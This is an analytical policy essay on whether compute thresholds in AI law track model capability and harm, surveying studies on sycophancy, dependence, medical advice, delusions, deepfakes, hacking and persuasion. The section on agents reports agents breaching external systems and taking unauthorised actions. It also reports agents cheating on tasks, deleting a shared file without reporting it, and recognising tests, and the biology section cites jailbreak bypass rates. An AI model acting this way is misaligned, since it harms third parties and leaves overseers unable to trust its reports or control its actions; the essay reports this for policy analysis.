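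Epoch's list ends in mid-2025, so it can't be used to test the forecasts for 2026. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the forecasts for 10^26 were too high, since Anthropic is among the few companies that could train many such models and says it mostly hasn't. Kumar and Manning assumed that the world's computing power for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would use 40 percent of it in 2025 and 2026 to train models for release. They divided that compute among large and small models as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. If developers now prefer to improve how they train smaller models, total compute can grow as predicted without producing as many giant models.

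### How quickly better methods lower the compute needed

Suppose that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of g each year. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 / g^t after t years, and it will reach 10^25 when g^t = 10:

t = ln 10 / ln g

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an Epoch estimate that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error falls threefold each year. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.303 / 1.099). The estimate doesn't capture much of what developers have learned to do after pretraining.

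A newer estimate tries to include those gains. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with the least compute up to that point, and measures how quickly the amount fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, it estimates that the compute needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development.

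| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute needed after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 × 10^24 |

MIRI's range is the best current estimate for this purpose, because lawmakers care about what finished models can do. But even its lower figure probably can't hold for long. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed to match it fell 16-fold a year, after three years it would be about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of what was used to train the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's guidelines. That seems too little to train a model as good as GPT-4. Some of the finished models being compared may also look efficient because they learned from a stronger model whose compute nobody counted.

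Researchers also disagree about where the savings come from. According to Epoch AI, most of them may come from better data, along with a few algorithmic changes that help more when a developer uses more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also finds that many past algorithmic improvements helped more at larger scales. This strengthens the case for compute thresholds, because a method that saves a lot of compute at 10^26 FLOP may do little for a developer with 10^23.

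OpenAI's data suggest that pretraining has recently improved much faster than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the prediction error of 13 OpenAI models for the evaluator METR. OpenAI had measured this error as log-perplexity on part of its own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

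The chart plots prediction error against release date, so it doesn't show whether better methods or more compute caused the jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and several increases in compute almost at once. If so, compute explains a good part of the jump.

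It is also unclear how much the models' abilities improved as a result. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that general capability indices show no matching change in trend. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

### Reinforcement learning, stronger teachers and longer answers

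Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The best score on an index kept by Epoch AI began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to this kind of training. The EU counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but this training still weakens the threshold as a guide to capability, because a FLOP used at that stage may add more capability than one used in pretraining.

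A developer can also train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a technique called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that this and similar ways of reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. In their direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. At that rate, a capability that would normally need 10^26 FLOP would need 4 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's.

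Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a company that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student. California's law would still cover this company, because training the teacher makes it a frontier developer. The method works better when another company has trained the teacher. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that in the EU the student could still be in the upper tier if benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities.

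Inference compute, the computation a finished model uses when it answers or acts, is the biggest gap in the law. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request than usual can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 while staying below every threshold discussed so far except the Commission's 10^23 test for a general-purpose model. For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

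If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, one of those longer answers, with 100 to 1,000 times more computation, would cost between ten cents and a dollar. A free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could not afford that, but a criminal who needs one working exploit easily could. The price is also falling. Epoch's *Data Insights* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

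*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them imposes duties based on inference compute. Developers also can't easily count inference compute before release, because the amount depends on how much of it customers later choose to use.

### Repairing the threshold

The EU already counts most of the compute that contributes to a model, but not the compute used to train the "teacher" of a distilled model. Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering any distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold, or else setting a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Either rule would be hard to apply to a company that trained its model on the outputs of a rival's chatbot, because the company wouldn't know how much compute the rival had used.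 No method of counting compute can correct for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

Lawmakers can lower the compute threshold as methods improve. California has to review its threshold every year, and the EU is reviewing its own. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold a year, cutting the threshold to a third at each annual review would roughly keep pace. If it falls 16-fold a year, the threshold will be more than ten times too high before the next review. A lower threshold also covers many more models. In 2023, Kumar and Manning's data included four models above 10^25 FLOP and 19 above 10^24.

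Regulators could also set a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect a rule covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far to capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of six to 35, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But one very large run can raise the threshold enough to exclude competitors trained more efficiently. After Grok-3 appeared in February 2025, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model released the same month, probably took about 3.4 × 10^25, although the estimate is rough. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may keep secret.

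Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, combined with a risk index based on several measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* gave policymakers similar advice. Cohere has a commercial interest in the matter, but an index based on several measures would be harder to evade than a single measure.

Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute" highly promising. It adjusts a FLOP count for the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP and methods three times as efficient as those of a reference year, the model's effective compute is 9 × 10^25 FLOP. But the multiplier is hard to establish, because published estimates of yearly progress range from 3 to 60 times, and a company that wants to stay below a regulatory threshold has a strong incentive to report a low one.

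Heim and Koessler also think it is misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because regulators can use the two together. But a regulator that tests only models above a compute threshold will miss dangerous small models, so it would also need to test some models below the threshold. It could choose those by their scores on public benchmarks, which would cost little and would probably have picked out the Claude models that McCandlish described.

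The European Commission seems to have expected to need more than a FLOP count. In October 2025 its Joint Research Centre published six outside studies that had informed the Commission's guidelines. One is about compute thresholds. The others cover how to categorise general-purpose models, decide when a modified model has become a new one, identify high-impact capabilities, use safety benchmarks, and measure a model's reach.

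None of these repairs deals with inference compute. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting what a model does while people are using it, and found that the technology behind 15 of them already exists commercially. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. None would be adequate against a well-resourced state, and someone who fine-tunes a model can remove the safeguards inside it. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than inspecting a training run. The ratings are largely Ansari's own judgement, though a second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

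### The missing data

To find out how well training compute still indicates capability, researchers would need the training compute of every leading model from several developers, with pretraining and later stages listed separately. They would also need each model's results on the same independent tests, and the inference compute it used to get them. They could then count how many models below a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations perform as well as typical models above it. If there were only a few, compute would still be a good first filter. If there were many in every year's releases, moving the threshold would not make compute a good filter.

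Developers have published only part of this information. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in response to OpenAI's, but both curves are plotted against time and leave out reinforcement learning. Outside assessors cannot report everything they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

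Regulators could collect compute figures in confidence, as the EU already does for the upper tier. But the Commission will have the least data on efficient models below the 10^25 threshold, because nobody has to report them. Regulators would need that data to judge whether the threshold is in the wrong place.

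## Does harm to users depend on how large the model is?

A model trained with more compute may be more capable without being more dangerous to its users, and it may be safer if it makes fewer mistakes. To justify applying rules against user harm only to large models, supporters have to show that a larger model harms a greater share of its users when the product and the audience stay the same. Those who would regulate products instead have to show that harm changes with the design or the audience when the model stays the same, and that model size makes little difference.

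The ideal experiment would randomly assign similar people to a small or a large model in the same app and follow them for months. Nobody seems to have done this. Most studies compare an older model with a newer one, and newer models also differ in their data, their safety training and the instructions the company gives them. Developers also rarely disclose how large their models are. A large model may harm more people in total because more people use it, but the number of users would measure that risk more directly than the model's size.

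### Dependence

The largest trial on dependence is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. After adjusting for time spent, people who used the engaging voice ended up about 0.11 points less emotionally dependent, on a five-point scale, than those who used text. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also slightly less dependent. These effects are small, but model size can't explain them because everyone used the same model.

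More worryingly, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and the advantages of voice faded with heavy use. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or, as a control, playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Neither trial provides much evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for six hours a day, since even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged only 28 minutes a day.

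A later trial isolates the effect of design more directly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes how researchers adjusted an AI's internal activity, by varying amounts, to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. They followed people over 20 daily sessions and found that the effects depended on the strength of the adjustment and the amount of exposure.

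Only surveys cover longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and linked companionship with the chatbot to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. Participants had chosen to use the app rather than being assigned to it, so other differences between them may explain the link.

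None of these studies compares a small model with a large one. There is fair evidence that design affects dependence, but almost no evidence on whether size does.

### Flattery

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and praise them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done 49 percent more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, and in each case the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases.

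The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who got a less agreeable one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they rated its answers as better and were keener to use it again. The experiment measured intentions straight after one conversation, so it can't show whether people later apologised.

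In another of the experiments, flattery worked about as well whether people believed the answer came from an AI or a human. California and New York require companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI, but these reminders therefore probably do little against flattery.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise users so lavishly that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI blamed training that had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer flattering answers. The update presumably changed the model's manner without changing its size.

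Model size does seem to affect a different kind of sycophancy, giving up a correct answer under pressure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an early study by Perez and colleagues, in which larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. Newer studies mostly find that larger models do this less often.

The most careful of these is by De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, who tested 56 open-weight models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. Each model chose between a true and a false answer to questions it could already answer correctly. The researchers then added pressure, for instance by telling it that an expert favoured the false answer. That made the models switch 55 percent of the time. The researchers measured how firmly a model held to the truth by a margin:

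S = ln P(true) − ln P(false)

If a model gives the true answer a probability of 90 percent and the false one 10 percent, its margin, the natural log of the ratio between them, is ln 9, or about 2.2. Pressure that lowers the margin by 1.5 reduces the true answer's probability to 67 percent, while a drop of 3 reduces it to 31 percent and makes the false answer more likely. Among models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, the larger ones started with wider margins, which also tended to change less under pressure. Below about 7 billion parameters, that training did not reliably help models resist pressure, and it made some of them much worse at resisting it.

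*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) likewise reports that larger models gave in less often, although a user's wrong opinion lowered every model's accuracy. *SyPS* (2026) found wide differences among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so size is not the whole explanation.

Greater ability can also make a model easier to mislead. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 accepted a wrong hint on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems, while the much older GPT-3.5 accepted none. The researchers' explanation is that a model must be fairly capable to construct an argument for the wrong answer. But on easier questions, GPT-3.5 accepted wrong hints 24 to 32 percent of the time.

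Small models usually pose the greater risk on questions with a right answer, so a rule that covered only large models would tend to miss the riskiest ones. But the models De Marez and colleagues tested are far smaller than frontier models, and there seems to be no similar test of whether a chatbot's size affects how much it flatters people about their quarrels.

### Medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

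On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent and 44.2 percent of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models also made serious mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models suggested a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or slightly more, but users often left it out of their final answer.

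The results were similar for all three models, although they probably fall on both sides of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The larger of the two original Llama 3 models had 70 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. By the formula for dense models, its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while GPT-4o's probably took more than 10^25. This comparison of size is rough because the models came from different companies and differed in other ways.

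All three models date from 2024, and a newer one might be better at asking about missing symptoms. A high exam score wouldn't show this, because Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients reliably predicted how well real people would do with the models.

In comparisons between older generations of models, the newer model generally does better, with exceptions. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* reports that GPT-3.5 gave inappropriate answers more often than GPT-4, but also that GPT-3.5 gave appropriate answers to a significant number of questions that the more advanced models answered inappropriately. A hospital that replaces its model with a newer one therefore can't assume that every answer will be at least as good.

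### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.07 percent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups may overlap.

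Such rare events are hard to count. Suppose 0.05 percent of users were planning suicide and OpenAI's detection system caught all of them. If it also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users, the estimate would be 0.15 percent, three times too high. The system can also miss people, which would make the estimate too low. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly.

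Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone suicidal. People already in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at night, and it may help some of them. Establishing harm requires knowing what would have happened without the chatbot, as it does in the lawsuits over users' deaths.

Answering this question requires comparing similar people who use different chatbots, or none. If one model doubled the share of users who show signs of planning suicide in a given week, from 0.15 to 0.3 percent, a trial would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At the lower rate, one or two of the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial would be expected to show such signs in a given week.

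A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial of that size by choosing at random who gets a new model first. It would have to measure the result outside the chat, for instance through follow-up surveys, because a model that discouraged people from mentioning suicide would reduce mentions in chats without making anyone safer.

OpenAI's percentages may still be the latest available. Researchers were citing them a year later, and the higher totals in *AI in Psychotherapy* come from multiplying the same percentages by 900 million users.

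OpenAI published a more useful comparison alongside them. It tested two versions of GPT-5, released about two months apart, on sets of deliberately difficult conversations:

| Subject of the conversation | Acceptable responses, August version | Acceptable responses, October version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

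OpenAI attributes the improvement to further training and work with clinicians, and doesn't mention a larger model. It wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and ran the automated grading, so the gains in ordinary use are probably smaller than those it reported. Clinicians judged that the new version gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

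One report suggests that extra computation helps. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations with people in acute distress to its reasoning models, which the company said apply safety rules more consistently. Reasoning models use more compute at inference, so this gain doesn't depend on a larger training run.

### Delusions

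Newspapers often write about "AI psychosis", meaning delusions that begin or get worse during long conversations with a chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that this is not a recognised diagnosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. He also had a substance-induced illness, so his case can't show what the chatbot caused.

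*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the messages of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. The researchers chose people who reported harm, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often chatbots do this with ordinary users.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013 percent) whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 cases and to set off new ones in only three. The true number may well be higher, because doctors who never ask about chatbot use can't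 record it.

Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model may not be the reason, since about 57 percent of the study period came after that date, and by then far more people were using chatbots. Bergson and colleagues say their study can't establish causation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the literature, reaches the same conclusion about the evidence on psychosis generally.

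Tests with invented users allow a fair comparison of models, though they can't show that anyone was harmed. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The invented user began by worrying about online privacy and gradually became delusional. The table shows some of the results. Haiku is Anthropic's small model and Opus its large one, and Flash is a lighter version of Google's Gemini Pro.

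| Model | First day it raised a possible mental health problem | Days on which it advised a break from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Never | 0 |

The results depend much more on the model's company and generation than on its size. The small Haiku 4.5 reacted three weeks earlier than the older, larger Opus 4, while Google's larger and smaller 2.5 models both failed. Reacting first isn't necessarily best, and Sterna and colleagues criticise Haiku for treating an ordinary worry as an illness and sending the user away too soon. GPT-5.1 recognised the problem but never suggested a break from the chatbot. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days could change in a repeat test.

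*Between Help and Harm* also found that newer small models can be safer than older ones. On messages from people in a mental health crisis, gpt-5-nano did significantly better than gpt-4o-mini.

The product around a model also makes a difference. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, with another AI playing a troubled or conspiracy-minded user. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o scored three times worse than GPT-5 for flattery, reinforcing delusions and similar behaviour. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as badly through the direct connection that software developers use as in the app, even though both were supposed to run the same model. When the researchers repeated a test of one such connection two months later, the result was reversed.

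A regulator that tests a model once, through its API, could therefore badly misjudge what people encounter in the app. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-5 remained sycophantic and rarely challenged the user, so a newer model can be clearly better and still not be safe.

### Fake intimate images

Fake intimate images mainly harm third parties. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in real photographs or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Grok did this in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

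The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit organisation, made a higher estimate that also included men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them as sexualised. That is 65 percent of the sample, which implies about 3 million sexualised images in total. The sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way, so mistakes in classification matter more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the organisation's estimate of 23,000 images of children, which is much less precise because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample.

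The product's design contributed a lot to the scale of the abuse. Anyone on X could make a request in public, and Grok posted the result where the victim and her acquaintances might see it. X restricted the feature on January 14, but Engadget reported that the same company's separate Grok app still let users undress real people in pictures.

Making fake sexual images of real people does not require a frontier model. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from 2022, has about a billion parameters and runs on a home gaming computer. Its developers reported about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. Assuming the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, that is roughly 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. People have fine-tuned small models like this one on photographs of a particular woman, and others have built them into apps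 that digitally undress the person in a picture.

Better image generators may make more convincing fakes, which could harm each victim more. No study seems to have compared the harm from large and small generators. A compute threshold could cover xAI, but it would miss someone who runs a small model at home. A ban on making or sharing intimate fakes applies to both, though the police would find it much harder to enforce against the home user.

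## Do society-wide harms come only from the largest models?

Someone can make a fake nude picture of a classmate with an AI model small enough to run on a home computer. Supporters of special rules for the largest models can concede this, because they worry more about attacks on power grids, engineered diseases and AI agents that escape control. If only the largest models could cause those harms, a compute threshold would cover the right models, even though it would miss the ones used to make fake pictures. The evidence that only the largest models could cause them varies a lot by harm.

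### Hacking

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and groups linked to governments were already using AI in their operations. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Dream had traced an automated attack on Taiwan's government to open-source AI agents. The attack may still have used a large model, because an open-source agent program can run on a closed frontier model. The larger danger is still a forecast. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

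*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking skills of closed models and models that anyone can download. Testers gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and let it attack simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Nobody was defending that network, so the test is weak evidence about well-guarded targets. The American testing body CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable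 than the strongest closed American models.

GLM-5.2 also cost less, at about $46 for a long attempt on the network compared with $85 for either Claude model. Safeguards on the open-weight models barely slowed the testers.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios, it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index of hacking ability. A single benchmark is weaker evidence than an index, and the closed models may have lost points by refusing some requests. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said it kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from training after pretraining. A regulator who counted only pretraining compute would have seen no difference between GLM-5.2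 and GLM-5.3.

Some attacks no longer need the best model. When programmers repair a flaw in the Firefox browser, the corrected code is public before every user has the update, and an attacker can study it to work out what was wrong. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers probably still need a frontier model to break into many hardened systems without human help, which is the ability that OpenAI rated Critical in Astra.

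### Biological weapons

The public evidence on biology is much thinner. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on September 18, mentions several "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". It doesn't specify which models were used, how far anyone got or whether the AI helped. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This precaution was sensible, but it doesn't prove that the models could have helped.

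Safeguards on closed models can be bypassed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by a security start-up, reports a 6.2 percent chance that a single request about biological weapons gets past the safeguards on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 47 percent chance of getting through at least once. The developer might ban the account before then, and an answer that gets through may still be useless in a laboratory. With an open-weight model, nobody can ban the user, who can also remove the safeguards, so the only protection left is any gaps in the model's knowledge.

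AISI warns that its hacking results can't be applied to other abilities, so it is hard to say how far smaller models lag in biology. The lag could be shorter than in hacking, or much longer. General models also may not be the right ones to watch. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Two incidents in 2026 made this risk concrete. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks,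 2026) gathers later disclosures about the attack. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. An agent that kills people or that nobody can shut down remains a projection.

Smaller models misbehave too, and some do it far more often than larger ones. Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 scenarios based on ordinary work and counted how often each one cheated to finish the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's lighter line, cheated in 62.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to free up disk space that deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. The seven models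 with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a company's training methods matter a good deal and that size is probably not the main cause of the difference.

Those are the same two companies whose agents broke into other organisations' systems. Newer models may behave better than the ones involved, and other companies may have had incidents that they missed or kept quiet. But there is no contradiction in any case, because a tendency to misbehave is different from the ability to do damage. The expected damage from a model depends on both:

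expected damage = number of tasks × share of tasks in which it misbehaves × average damage each time

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as Astra, but if Astra did 100 times as much damage on each occasion, Astra would still be more dangerous per task. Such a gap is possible because an agent that can't hack can delete the wrong file but can't break into a health service. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's similar warning that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. However, companies tend to use cheap models for far more of their work, which gives those models more opportunities to cause harm.

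The rates are uncertain. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss some cases. Astra's 0.8 percent may also be too low, since OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than earlier models did. Nobody seems to have shown that a model's score on office chores predicts whether it will attack another company, although Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that small cheats are a warning of serious ones.

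A rule for large models covers the agents that can do the most damage, but it misses many of those most likely to go wrong. A company that gives a small, unreliable agent access to its customers' records creates a serious risk without training a model.

### Persuasion

AI can now persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change British participants' minds on policy questions. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI moved participants by about 13 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9.

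The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, debaters who had practised against it did just as well. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

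In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, although the canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

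All these people had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people without telling them. They built an assistant and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks. For some voters, they then instructed it to argue against the voter's view of universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. After eight weeks, support for a monthly payment of $1,500 had moved 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 percentage points.

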